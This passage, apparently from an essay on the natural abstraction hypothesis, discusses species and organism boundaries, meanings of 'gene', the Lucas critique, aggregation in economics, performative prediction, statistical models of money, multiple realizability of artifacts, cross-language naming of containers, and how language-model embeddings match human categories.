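But Mayr and the hunters had the same kind of eyes and brain. Ludwig describes a classroom exercise in which the anthropologist Brent Berlin had his students sort colourful Amazonian bird skins. Their piles closely matched those of ornithologists and of the Huambisa and Aguaruna people of northern Peru. The students needed no knowledge of the forest, so shared human vision could explain the agreement just as well as obvious gaps between the birds could.

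Mayr's comparison also covered only one place. A species' nearest relatives often live somewhere else, so a local naturalist sees gaps between species that would partly fill in over a larger area. A naturalist in central Siberia would probably recognise two kinds of greenish warbler, but would have more trouble separating them after following the birds around the Tibetan Plateau.

Folk and scientific classifications agree less outside birds. Among the Tzeltal Maya in Mexico, 61 percent of basic plant categories corresponded to scientific species. For animals the figure ranged from 44 to 92 percent, depending on how researchers counted. The Tzeltal divide larger mushrooms into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and ones that grow on wood, and they group inedible, poisonous and unfamiliar mushrooms into a single category, *bol lu'*.

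*Bol lu'* could be dismissed as a practical label because it supports few predictions beyond whether something is safe to eat. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala classify bats with birds, and that category can't be dismissed for the same reason. Ludwig points out that both have wings, light bones and a high metabolism, eat fruit and insects, and spread seeds. The Itza' category may be more useful than "mammal" for predicting what will happen in a forest, though "mammal" is much better for predicting how an animal feeds its young.

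### How many organisms?

The boundaries of a single organism can be as unclear as those of a species. Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah, covers about 43 hectares and has roughly 47,000 trunks. All of them grew as shoots from a root system that began with one seed, so they are one organism by the genetic criterion. They fit the physiological criterion, that an organism's parts depend on each other to stay alive, less clearly. The trunks can share water and sugar through their roots, but each has its own leaves and can survive if its connection to the others breaks. By the evolutionary criterion, an organism is a unit that reproduces and competes. The whole grove can crowd out another grove as it spreads, but trunks also acquire their own mutations, and a separated part can go on spreading by itself.

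A siphonophore, such as the Portuguese man o' war, also grows from a single egg. It consists of many units, some of which catch prey while others digest food or reproduce. Each unit has the anatomy of a whole animal and corresponds to a free-living polyp or jellyfish in related species. A siphonophore is therefore a colony if judged by its evolutionary origin. But the units can't survive for long alone, and natural selection acts mainly on the whole colony, so it is one organism if judged by physiology and present-day selection.

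A lichen looks and functions like one plant-like body, but it consists of a fungus living with very distantly related algae or photosynthetic bacteria. Some lichens spread through small fragments that contain both partners, so the partnership reproduces as a unit. In others, the fungus releases spores that must meet a new partner, so the two lineages have separate histories.

These criteria are useful for different questions. A logger wants to count aspen trunks, while a conservationist needs to know whether the trunks are genetically identical, because one disease could then kill the whole grove. In the grove, the DNA sequence is redundant across trunks, but a trunk's age and health are not. In a lichen, a sample of the alga reveals which fungus it lives with only if the partnership is exclusive. Physics and biology determine all of these facts, but the facts don't settle which of them we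 should use to define "organism".

### Two meanings of "gene"

Gregor Mendel inferred units of inheritance from how traits passed between generations of pea plants, long before anyone knew what they were made of. Molecular biologists later used the word "gene" for a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein or another working molecule. Both uses are still common, and they often refer to different things.

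A stretch of DNA can belong to more than one gene. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the same letters can specify different proteins if reading starts one letter later. In φX174, a virus that infects *E. coli*, one gene lies entirely inside another in this way. A single mutation there can change both proteins, so the two genes can't always change or be inherited independently.

Other genes come in pieces. In animals and plants, other DNA usually separates the parts of a gene that specify a protein. The cell cuts this DNA out of its working copy of the gene and can often join the remaining parts in different ways. One fruit fly gene, *Dscam1*, can in principle produce 38,016 different proteins, so the rule "one gene, one protein" is far from accurate.

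A unit of inheritance need not match a molecular gene. The unusual block on chromosome 4A that Irwin and colleagues found in the warblers contains about 20 genes, which birds inherit together because the block rarely recombines. The evolutionary biologist George Williams defined a gene as any piece of chromosome that lasts long enough for natural selection to act on it, and by that definition the whole block could be one gene.

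The length of such a piece depends on the period of interest. In humans, recombination has about a 1 percent chance per generation of breaking a stretch of a million letters, so the stretch's chance of surviving 100 generations intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Over 10,000 generations, only a stretch of about 10,000 letters has the same chance, and many human genes are longer than that. The right unit shrinks as the period gets longer, just as the right summary of stirred air did.

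### Clusters, pluralism and lineages

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. His account fits the microbes well, because DNA exchange and a shared way of life keep their properties together. It fits the warblers less well, because interbreeding holds neighbouring populations together but not the ends of the ring. Ludwig prefers a variant by Matthew Slater, who drops the mechanism and requires only that the cluster be stable enough for someone who observes some of the properties to reliably infer the others.

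Slater's requirement is close to redundancy, and Wentworth and Lorell treat dogs similarly. They regard the general properties of dogs as a natural latent over large random sets of dogs. A single dog may be unusual, but two random sets of 10,000 dogs will have nearly the same statistics and be nearly independent given those statistics. This test is too easy, however, because large random samples from any collection pass it, including one that is half dogs and half violins.

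Wentworth and Lorell also have a stricter test. The label "dog" should be a natural latent over one animal's features, so that its face, bark or genome alone is enough to identify it as a dog, and its features are mostly independent given that it is one. The mixed collection fails this test because, within it, an object that has strings can still be predicted to have no fur. Dogs don't pass perfectly either, because a dachshund's short legs still predict its long body. A full summary would have to include breeds.

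The claim that the same cluster will appear whichever features one starts from, as long as they are varied enough, is plausible for dogs but not for bats, which fall with birds on many ecological features and with mammals on genetic and anatomical ones. John Dupré's pluralism allows for such cases. He holds that there are many equally legitimate ways to classify living things, each of which tracks real similarities, and that people's purposes determine which to use. Pluralism also easily covers aspens, lichens and genes. But it doesn't explain why Mayr and the hunters agreed about almost every bird when their purposes were so different.

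Ludwig (2017), in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"*, suggests replacing the single notion of a natural kind with several ways in which a classification can be non-arbitrary. He also draws on Laura Franklin-Hall's idea of a "categorical bottleneck", a category that would serve inquirers with widely different aims and abilities, which is nearly the definition of a natural abstraction. Most bird species seem to qualify, at least for people, while *bol lu'* clearly does not. Because a bottleneck can exist for birds but not for mushrooms, each group of living things needs its own evidence.

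The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a historical individual, like a family or a nation, rather than a kind, like gold. A tiger is part of its species because of its ancestry, whatever it looks like. On this view, a species can change completely over time, and its boundaries can be blurred, as the warblers' are. The view is harder to apply to lichens, whose partners have separate ancestors, and to bacteria that exchange genes, because their DNA has no single family tree.

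Natural latents depend on shared information, whether or not it has a shared origin. For DNA, the distinction rarely matters in practice. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 letters, so organisms that share long stretches of DNA almost certainly inherited them from a common source. The distinction matters more for body shape, since sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently. If an animal with the body and DNA of a tiger somehow evolved on another planet, Hull would say that it was not a tiger. A natural latent over the features of tigers would still include it, because someone who knew about tigers could predict its anatomy and most of its behaviour as well as they could a tiger's.

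## What happens when people react to the aggregate?

People react to summaries of their own behaviour, whereas gas molecules don't speed up because someone has read a thermometer. A shopkeeper who hears that inflation has reached 5 percent may raise prices, and a government may cut spending after a disappointing figure for GDP (gross domestic product, the total value of what a country produces in a year). An economic aggregate can therefore help cause the behaviour it summarizes. This doesn't break any step of the physical argument, since news also travels from neighbour to neighbour, but a summary can stop working because people have started to use it.

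### The Lucas critique

By the 1960s, many economists believed that governments faced a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Past data showed low unemployment when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. The large forecasting models of the time implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that such models could not predict the effects of a new policy, however well they forecast under the old one.

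His example has sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. When that price rises unexpectedly, either customers want more of these particular goods or all prices are going up. Only the first is a reason to produce more. The seller can't tell which has happened, and so produces somewhat more. Across the whole economy,

output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

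where β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own goods have become more valuable, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market. Unemployment falls when output is above trend.

Suppose θβ is 0.8 and inflation has varied around 2 percent for decades, so everyone expects 2 percent. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a line with a slope of 0.8 and concludes that 6 percent inflation would keep output 3.2 percent above trend. If the government acts on this advice, the results are:

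| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output predicted from the old line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual year under the old policy | 2% | 3% | 0.8% above trend | 0.8% above trend |
| First year of the new policy | 2% | 6% | 3.2% above trend | 3.2% above trend |
| Once people expect 6 percent | 6% | 6% | 3.2% above trend | On trend |
| First year back at 2 percent | 6% | 2% | On trend | 3.2% below trend |

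More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. If half of any unusual inflation tends to carry over into the next year, the economist will find that last year's inflation also matters, with a coefficient of −0.4. The two coefficients add up to an apparent long-run trade-off of 0.4, but the true trade-off is still zero.

The slope can also change. Lucas derives θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ measures how much relative prices vary across markets and σ measures how unpredictable the general price level is. With τ at 2 percentage points and σ at 1, θ is 0.8. If policy becomes so erratic that σ rises to 4, θ falls to 0.2, because sellers learn that a surprise in their own price is usually weak evidence about their own market.

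The relation between output and *unexpected* inflation survives the change of policy. Lucas expected β to be reasonably stable over time, and between economies at similar levels of development, because it depends on how easily people can store goods and how willing they are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ to vary systematically with policy towards total demand. In Lucas's economy, facts about individual tastes and technology therefore outlast the relation between the aggregates, whereas in a gas the total energy outlasts the details of individual molecules.

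The error can be large. Lucas considers a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms would treat any change in the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Assuming a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent annual depreciation, Lucas calculates that a credit that lasts one year and then stays off for an average of five years raises investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implies. He warns that a more realistic treatment of delays would probably reduce the figure.

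Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, but he pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, mostly ignored data from before 1947, and adjusted the results when recent errors all went in one direction. These habits make sense if the relations between aggregates drift. Because of them, a good forecasting record doesn't show that a relation will hold under a new policy.

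Keynesian economists questioned how much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his argument explained. Because people may take years to revise their expectations, that history affects the argument's practical importance, though not its logic. One could also repair the summary by adding expected inflation, much as an observer of iron can add its present magnetization. Expected inflation is harder to measure than magnetization, though, and may depend on anything people know about the government.

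### Adding up households

Even if nobody reacts to an aggregate, it may leave out information that matters. Suppose Ann spends 50 cents of every extra dollar on food and Ben spends 10 cents. If 100 dollars pass from Ben to Ann, their total income stays the same but their spending on food rises by 40 dollars. Total income is therefore not enough to predict total spending on food.

The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total income is enough to determine total spending on each good, however that income is distributed. At any given prices, households can differ in how much they spend on each good at a given income, but every household must split an extra dollar among goods in the same way, whatever its income. Real households don't meet this condition, since poor families generally spend a larger share of extra income on food than rich families do.

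In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a similar problem in financial markets. Two markets may hold the same total number of Apple and Google shares but trade them at different prices, because wealth is distributed differently among their investors. Suppose Ann always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and one third in Google, while Ben does the opposite. There are 150 shares of each company. If Ann and Ben are equally rich, the two companies' shares have the same price. If Ann owns nearly everything, an Apple share is worth almost twice as much as a Google share. Earlier trades determine who is rich, so prices depend on the market's history as well as its present totals.

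Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a more general result in the 1970s. Even if every consumer chooses rationally, total demand doesn't have to follow simple rules such as falling when a price rises. It must fit within the total budget, and it can't change just because all prices and incomes double. Within those limits, as long as no price is close to zero, almost any smooth pattern of total demand could come from some population of rational consumers.

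The theorem allows a mathematician to choose the consumers' tastes and wealth freely, so it doesn't show that real markets behave strangely. If tastes are similar and the distribution of income changes slowly, total income may predict spending well for years. But that regularity comes from facts about the particular population. In a gas, collisions redistribute energy until the total determines how many molecules are fast and how many are slow. Trade doesn't generally erase the initial distribution of wealth in this way.

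### What counts as GDP

GDP also depends on decisions about what to count and how to weight it. In 2014 Nigeria's statistics office adopted a more recent base year and counted industries such as telecommunications and film more fully. Nigeria's measured GDP rose so sharply that it became the largest in Africa. The government's debt became a smaller share of GDP, even though the revision didn't change how much Nigerians had produced.

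Measured growth in output depends on which base year's prices are used. Suppose a country's harvest grows from 100 sacks of grain to 110 while its phone calls grow from 10 to 200. A sack costs 1 dollar throughout, but the price of a call falls from 5 dollars to 10 cents. At the old prices, output grows from 150 dollars to 1,110, more than sevenfold. At the new prices, output of the same grain and calls grows from 101 dollars to 130, or by 29 percent.

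The international rules change too. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the current standard, treats data as an asset that firms can produce. If a firm spends 100 dollars collecting data for its own long-term use, statisticians can now record an investment where they previously recorded only a cost, which raises GDP by about 100 dollars.

A collapse in production would lower GDP under any reasonable set of rules, so these conventions don't make it arbitrary. But they matter more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because two statistical offices with different rules produce different summaries, not the same summary in different units. Anyone can convert a temperature from one scale to the other, but converting a growth rate from old prices to new ones requires the separate figures for grain and calls.

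### Option prices and human kinds

A theory can also change the prices it describes. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at an agreed price. The Black-Scholes formula, which Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton developed in the early 1970s, calculates what an option should cost if share prices move randomly in a particular way. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that option prices in Chicago at first differed noticeably from the formula's prices, then moved closer as traders relied on it to find options that were too cheap or too expensive.

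After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. Options that protect their owners against a large fall in share prices have since tended to cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie concluded that the formula had helped to create the pattern it described, and that the pattern was not permanent. The first claim is harder to establish, because cheaper trading could also have brought prices closer to the formula. Either way, the reversal shows that a formula can fit prices well for many years without reflecting a lasting feature of markets.

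The philosopher Ian Hacking described a similar process, which he called a looping effect, in the classification of people. A psychiatric diagnosis can change how patients understand themselves and how others treat them. The patients' behaviour may then change until the original description no longer fits, and psychiatrists revise it. Microbes also respond to what people do to them, for example by evolving resistance to a drug, but they aren't aware of how people classify them.

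### Why a reactive aggregate can still be useful

Prices have some of the properties of a natural latent. A trader can learn the price of copper from any of thousands of screens, contracts and invoices, so the price is highly redundant. Prices also carry information over long distances. If frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, a café owner in Norway pays more for beans and may use fewer, without hearing about the frost. The price conveys one consequence of the frost and almost nothing else about it.

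The café owner also can't tell from the price alone whether coffee has become scarcer or more popular, which resembles the confusion of Lucas's sellers. And publishing a number easily creates redundancy. Every newspaper that reports a country's GDP prints the same figure, and would do so even if the statistics office had made an arithmetic mistake. The figure is therefore a good natural latent over newspapers even if it summarizes production badly.

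A mistaken or arbitrary figure can still matter for prediction. If a central bank sets interest rates using an official price index, anyone predicting those rates has to know the index, including its peculiarities. Wentworth accepts that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural when influential enough agents use it. This supports the shared-use reading of his hypothesis, at least for minds that have to deal with those agents, but not the fixed-variables reading, because a country with a different history might have adopted a different index, and capable minds there would have learned that one.

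### Forecasts that stay right

A forecast that people react to can still be accurate if it takes their reaction into account. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized this idea mathematically. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecasting model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that appear after people have responded to it, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged.

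One of their examples, a biased coin, can also represent a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. Suppose that if the bank treated everyone alike, 70 percent of the riskier group and 30 percent of the safer group would default. When the bank forecasts a default rate above 50 percent for a group, it charges that group higher interest rates, which raise the group's actual default rate by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50 percent. Forecasts below 50 percent lower the default rate in the same proportion.

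If the bank forecasts 70 percent for the riskier group, 74 percent default. If it updates its forecast to 74 percent, the rate becomes 74.8 percent, and the next update brings it to 74.96 percent. The stable forecast f satisfies

f = 0.70 + 0.2 × (f − 0.50)

which gives f = 0.75. When the bank forecasts 75 percent, 75 percent default. The matching forecast for the safer group is 25 percent.

The stable forecast is accurate, but it doesn't give the bank the best score. Forecasters often measure their errors by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable point, this average is 0.1875. If the bank instead forecasts 83.3 percent for the riskier group and 16.7 percent for the safer one, the actual rates are 76.7 and 23.3 percent. Each forecast is off by almost 7 percentage points, but the average squared error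 falls to 0.1833 because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if people's reaction is weak enough and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved. In the bank example, each round cuts the forecast's distance from the stable point by four fifths. They also showed that a stable point may not exist. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50 percent, and otherwise all use it and create one. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting a jam with certainty and predicting a clear road, and every forecast is wrong.

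*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have a much larger error than the best available one, and that retraining can even lead to the model with the largest error. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines people's response in terms of a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. This is sensible because two networks with different parameters but the same predictions should have the same effect on borrowers.

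*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, notes that retraining can reach different stable points from different starting points, which is the most important complication for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A bank run is a simple example. Depositors who trust a forecast that their bank will survive leave their money in it and it survives, but if they trust a forecast that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Both forecasts are stable, so two equally capable forecasters could make opposite predictions about identical banks with identical depositors and both be right.

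Lucas's economy also has many stable points. He assumes that people's expectations match the inflation that policy produces on average, an assumption the economist John Muth named rational expectations. An expectation of 2 percent inflation is stable if the government delivers 2 percent, and the same is true of 6 percent, so which point the economy settles at depends on the government's policy.

### A conservation law for money

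Some physicists have looked for an economic quantity that behaves like energy, and *Statistical mechanics of money* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2000) proposes money. When one person pays another, the payer's balance falls by as much as the recipient's rises. Ordinary people aren't allowed to print money, so the total in a closed economy stays the same, like the total energy of colliding molecules.

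Suppose two people with balances m₁ and m₂ trade and end up with m₁′ and m₂′. If every such trade is exactly as likely as its reverse, the distribution of money P settles down when

P(m₁) P(m₂) = P(m₁′) P(m₂′)

for all balances with the same total. Only an exponential distribution satisfies this:

P(m) = (1/T) · exp(−m/T)

Here T is the average amount of money per person and corresponds to temperature. If the average is 1,000 dollars, about 63 percent of people have less than that, 10 percent have less than 100 dollars, and fewer than 1 percent have more than 5,000.

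Drăgulescu and Yakovenko confirmed this in simulations where everyone began with the same amount and randomly chosen pairs exchanged money. They got the same result whether each payment was a small fixed sum or a random fraction of the average balance, and when they added firms that borrowed, paid wages and sold goods. When they let people borrow up to 800 units, the distribution was still exponential, but its temperature rose from 1,000 to 1,800. Yakovenko and Rosser (2009) add in *Colloquium* that without a limit on debt, the distribution keeps spreading and never settles.

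Conservation alone isn't enough to produce the exponential. Suppose each payer hands over a third of their money. Someone with 900 dollars pays 300 to someone who has 300, and both now have 600. If the second person then pays a third back, the two have 800 and 400, not the original 900 and 300. Such trades are not reversible, and in simulations they leave very few people with almost nothing. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) likewise finds that the exponential requires particular rules of exchange. No law of economics guarantees that payments are reversible in the way the laws of motion do for molecules.

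Whether money is conserved also depends on law and bookkeeping. A central bank can create money, and ordinary banks create deposits when they lend. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko preserve conservation by counting each debt as negative money, but this differs from the definitions economists use, so suitable statistics are hard to find. Wealth isn't conserved even when debts are counted this way. Ludwig and Yakovenko (2021), in *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution in the USA in 1983–2018*, point out that trillions of dollars of wealth disappeared and then returned when share prices swung in early 2020, although many shareholders hadn't bought or sold anything.

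Nobody has properly tested the prediction about money. Yakovenko and Rosser suggested using bank balances but could not obtain the data, and Ludwig and Yakovenko still described such data as difficult to get. Researchers have instead studied income, which tax agencies report. Ludwig and Yakovenko find that an exponential distribution describes the incomes of more than 90 percent of the US population from 1983 to 2018. The incomes of the richest few percent follow a power law, which has many more very high earners than an exponential would. When the lower group's incomes are divided by their average for that year, the curves for different years nearly coincide, apart from small differences in the early 1980s. That one average per year therefore summarizes the distribution of most incomes quite well.

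This regularity doesn't support the conservation law, because income is a flow of money per year and nothing conserves it. Ludwig and Yakovenko explain the exponential by assuming that changes in wages don't depend on how much a person already earns. They assume that the rich, by contrast, receive returns in proportion to what they have. *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) similarly separates employees, whose wages change by additive steps, from owners, whose returns are multiplicative.

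The economist Markus Schneider (2018), in *Revisiting the thermal and superthermal two-class distribution of incomes*, also doubts that the fit is as good as it looks. Physicists had relied on a graph in which exponential data form a straight line, but data from a log-normal distribution, which economists often assume for wages, can look nearly straight on the same graph. In formal tests on American tax data from three years, the exponential with a power-law tail fit better than a log-normal alone, but adding a log-normal component improved the fit further. Schneider notes that an exponential can arise whenever a quantity has a lower limit and a constant mean, so it is poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

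Comparisons between countries show how much the distribution depends on institutions. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 percent when one person has all of it. If two spouses' incomes are independent and each follows the exponential distribution, the coefficient for families should be 37.5 percent. Yakovenko and Rosser report that the average for the developed countries of North America and western Europe is close to this. But they put the Nordic countries in the mid-20s, which reflects their redistributive welfare states, and many Latin American countries above 50 percent, which they link to social patterns from the colonial era. The coefficient doesn't depend on a country's average income, so the shape of the distribution must differ between these countries. By contrast, the velocities of gas molecules at equilibrium have the same distribution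 everywhere, apart from the temperature.

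## Can physics pick out tools, money and values?

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up about 86 percent of the value of the country's cash. A chemist who analysed one before and after midnight would have found no difference.

Many everyday concepts group things by what people do with them, whatever they are made of. A chair can be wood, steel or plastic. Some corkscrews pull the cork out with a lever, while others grip it between two thin blades and have no screw. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) explains "multiple" as variation in the materials and mechanisms that can make up one type of thing. Multiple realizability is a problem for the fixed-variables reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because nothing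 in an object's own physics seems to correspond to "corkscrew" or "money".

### Money, jade and pain

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, accepted that every payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. He denied that the kinds economists use must therefore match kinds in physics. His example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If two silver coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the light coin and keep the heavy one. To reduce this law to physics, one would need a physical description that fits every monetary exchange and nothing else:

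monetary exchange ↔ shells change hands in way A, or printed paper changes hands in way B, or someone signs a check in way C, or ...

Fodor calls such a description "wildly disjunctive". Someone who had watched all of history could perhaps complete the list, but it would still omit forms of money that people could have invented and never did, so it would be a record of what happened and not a law. Fodor compares it to the property of having been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which is physically definite but appears in no law of any science. He regards this as an empirical bet. Money could have turned out to be a physical kind, but he thinks that would be an enormous coincidence.

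Having many physical forms doesn't make a concept unphysical. Temperature has no single microscopic description either, as the box of light showed. But a thermometer works on both light and gas, because heat flows between any two bodies in contact until their temperatures match. Contact with a banknote reveals only paper and ink, not its value, which depends on what shopkeepers and banks will do when someone hands it to them.

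Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, thought Fodor's argument caused trouble for higher-level kinds. Jade is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists examined millions of pieces of green jade and then discovered that every one was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" would therefore differ from a normal scientific law, because observed cases would not make unobserved ones more likely to fit.

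Without this requirement, evidence would be far too easy to find. Green emeralds would support the claim that all emeralds and ravens are green, and hence that all ravens are green. Dividing emeralds into African and non-African ones causes no such problem, because the two groups are similar in the ways that matter.

Kim's main concern was psychology. If pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, he sees no reason to treat it differently from jade. We could infer little about Martians from evidence that random sharp pains make humans anxious. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, rejects his conclusion that multiple realization disqualifies psychological kinds from science.

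Money passes Kim's test better than jade does. Evidence about silver coins supports predictions about shells if the two have something relevant in common. They do, but the common feature lies in the people who use them. For example, anyone who can settle a debt with the less valuable of two objects has a reason to keep the other. The category "money" is therefore useful for predicting what people will do, but not how the objects will react to being heated.

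Rosenberg (2001) attributes all multiple realization outside basic physics to natural selection. Selection favours useful effects regardless of the structures that produce them, so different structures with the same effect accumulate. Rosenberg adds that these structures will eventually differ in other important ways, which makes strict laws about them unlikely. Similarly, a buyer can predict that an unfamiliar corkscrew will remove a cork and fit in a hand, because manufacturers abandon designs that don't, but can't predict whether a magnet will attract it.

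### Broken clocks and borrowed stones

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases a thing's function on its history rather than on whether it currently works, so a broken clock is still a clock. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because animals whose hearts pumped well left descendants with similar hearts. Likewise, manufacturers kept copying clocks because earlier clocks told the time. A completely new device can take its function from its designer's purpose.

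*Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson 2003) defines artifacts mainly by what their makers intended. As Koslicki summarizes the view, a clock is the product of a largely successful attempt to make a clock, by someone whose idea of a clock largely matches that of earlier clockmakers. Without the requirement of success, someone could solder two wires together and correctly call the result a clock.

These accounts can give different answers for objects with the same physical structure:

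| Object | Copied from things that did the job? | Made to do the job? | In use for the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped clock on a kitchen wall | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stage prop with the same parts, built only to look like a clock | No | No | No |
| A river stone that a camper uses to hammer tent pegs | No | No | Yes |
| An identical stone still in the river | No | No | No |

The stopped clock and the prop could match atom for atom, and so could the two stones. Physical structure therefore can't determine which of them is a clock or a hammer. The camper's stone counts as a hammer only if use is enough to make it one. It is not an artifact under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires that someone intentionally made the object for a purpose. The maker need not be human. A New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and lifted things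 with it.

Even intention doesn't account for everything people make. Thomasson points out that a path can form because many people take the same short cut across a field, although none of them meant to make one. Villages can grow in the same way.

Past use often leaves marks, so an archaeologist can distinguish a hammerstone from nearby stones by the pits on its surface. But the first few blows may leave no detectable marks, and no examination of a rupee note would have revealed what the government had announced.

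### What cars leave behind

An observer who can't find an object's role inside the object can look elsewhere. Chan and colleagues think cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees, although philosophers dispute whether artifacts can be natural kinds. Like the DNA of an oak, the design of a car exists in many copies. Suppose an observer knows only that two wheel bolts on a certain model are 100 to 120 millimetres apart, and that factory errors are typically 0.05 millimetres. Measuring the distance on one car then provides about 6 bits of information about the same distance on any other. Given the intended distance, measurements of different cars are nearly independent. Drawings, repair manuals and spare wheels also record the intended distance.

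That makes the design of one model an approximate natural latent. Cars in general also leave traces, in petrol stations, driving tests, insurance contracts and the width of parking spaces. A visitor to an empty city with no cars left could still work out roughly how large cars had been, how fast they went and that people sat in them.

Some artifacts have better short summaries than most natural things, because engineers design them that way. Chan and colleagues describe how one can usually ignore the individual electrons in a computer and track only voltages, then ignore exact voltages and track only zeros and ones. The second step works because each logic gate restores a slightly weak signal to full strength before passing it on, so small errors disappear instead of growing as they do in a gas.

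But the physics of a logic gate doesn't by itself determine which logical operation the gate performs. Some gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1, such a gate is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same gate is an OR gate, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Swapping the labels doesn't change the natural latent, but what the gate does in a calculator depends on which convention the rest of the machine follows.

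The defence of "car" therefore works for a world that contains drivers, factories and roads. If a single car were drifting through another galaxy, most of what makes it distinctive would no longer help to predict anything around it, and the same would be true of the last oak on Earth. The summary of an artifact has to include its users, just as the summary of an active fluid had to include the wall.

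This is a limited concession if the aim is to communicate with an AI that lives among people. Thomasson's account of money even suggests that outsiders could learn such concepts by ordinary scientific methods. On her view, a society creates money by collectively accepting conditions under which something counts as money. Its members can't be wrong that those conditions are sufficient, because their acceptance makes them sufficient. Foreigners have to discover what counts as money by observation, and they can be wrong about it, just as anyone can be wrong about trees.

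The physical argument is weaker for tools and money than for gases. Chaos and conservation laws explain why anyone would summarize a gas by its energy, but many cars share a design because people copy it, and money keeps its role because people go on accepting it. A capable observer could not learn the concept of money by studying a society that had never used it, even though that society's physics was the same as ours.

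### Sixty containers in three languages

Even people who use similar objects may divide them up differently. In *Knowing versus Naming*, the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) showed 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish, who named each one and sorted them by similarity. The three groups agreed closely about which containers were similar but grouped them quite differently by name.

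Furniture is a simpler example. English separates seats for one person (*chair*) from seats for several (*sofa*), while Chinese separates hard seats (*yizi*) from upholstered ones (*shafa*). Suppose a shop has equal numbers of hard dining chairs, upholstered armchairs and sofas. The armchairs go with the dining chairs in English and with the sofas in Chinese, even though speakers of both languages can see how wide a seat is and whether it is soft. The word in either language gives 0.92 bits of information about which of the three types a piece of furniture is, but the two words share only 0.25 bits.

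These findings are better evidence that people perceive objects alike than that they categorize them alike. They also weaken Wentworth's argument from how easily children learn words. Children in Beijing and Boston both learn their own language's words for seats from few examples, so easy learning doesn't show that only one set of categories is available. Wentworth could reply that words are only rough labels for underlying concepts. That may be true, but then he can't treat a word's existence as evidence that the concept is natural.

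Shared human perception could explain why people agree about which containers are similar, as it could for the names for birds. Containers everywhere also have to suit human hands and kitchens. A mind with a different body might care much less about whether a container has a handle.

### Do language models have human categories?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with those inside more than 40 language models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For the human categories, they digitized three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fitted categories such as "bird" or "furniture". Together, the studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

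A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Shani and colleagues used a standard algorithm to group words with similar embeddings, without telling it the human categories. They then measured how well the groups matched those categories, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Comparison with human judgments | Result |
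|---|---|
| Categories, from embeddings of isolated words | About 0.45 on average |
| Categories, from each model's best internal layer | About 0.55 |
| Categories, from BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters | 0.60 |
| Typicality, for most models that generate text | Correlation below 0.15 |
| Typicality, for BERT | Correlation of 0.38 |

All the models matched human categories much better than chance, but size made little difference. BERT-large did at least as well as models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler systems that learn only from which words occur near each other, scored nearly as well as the best modern models.

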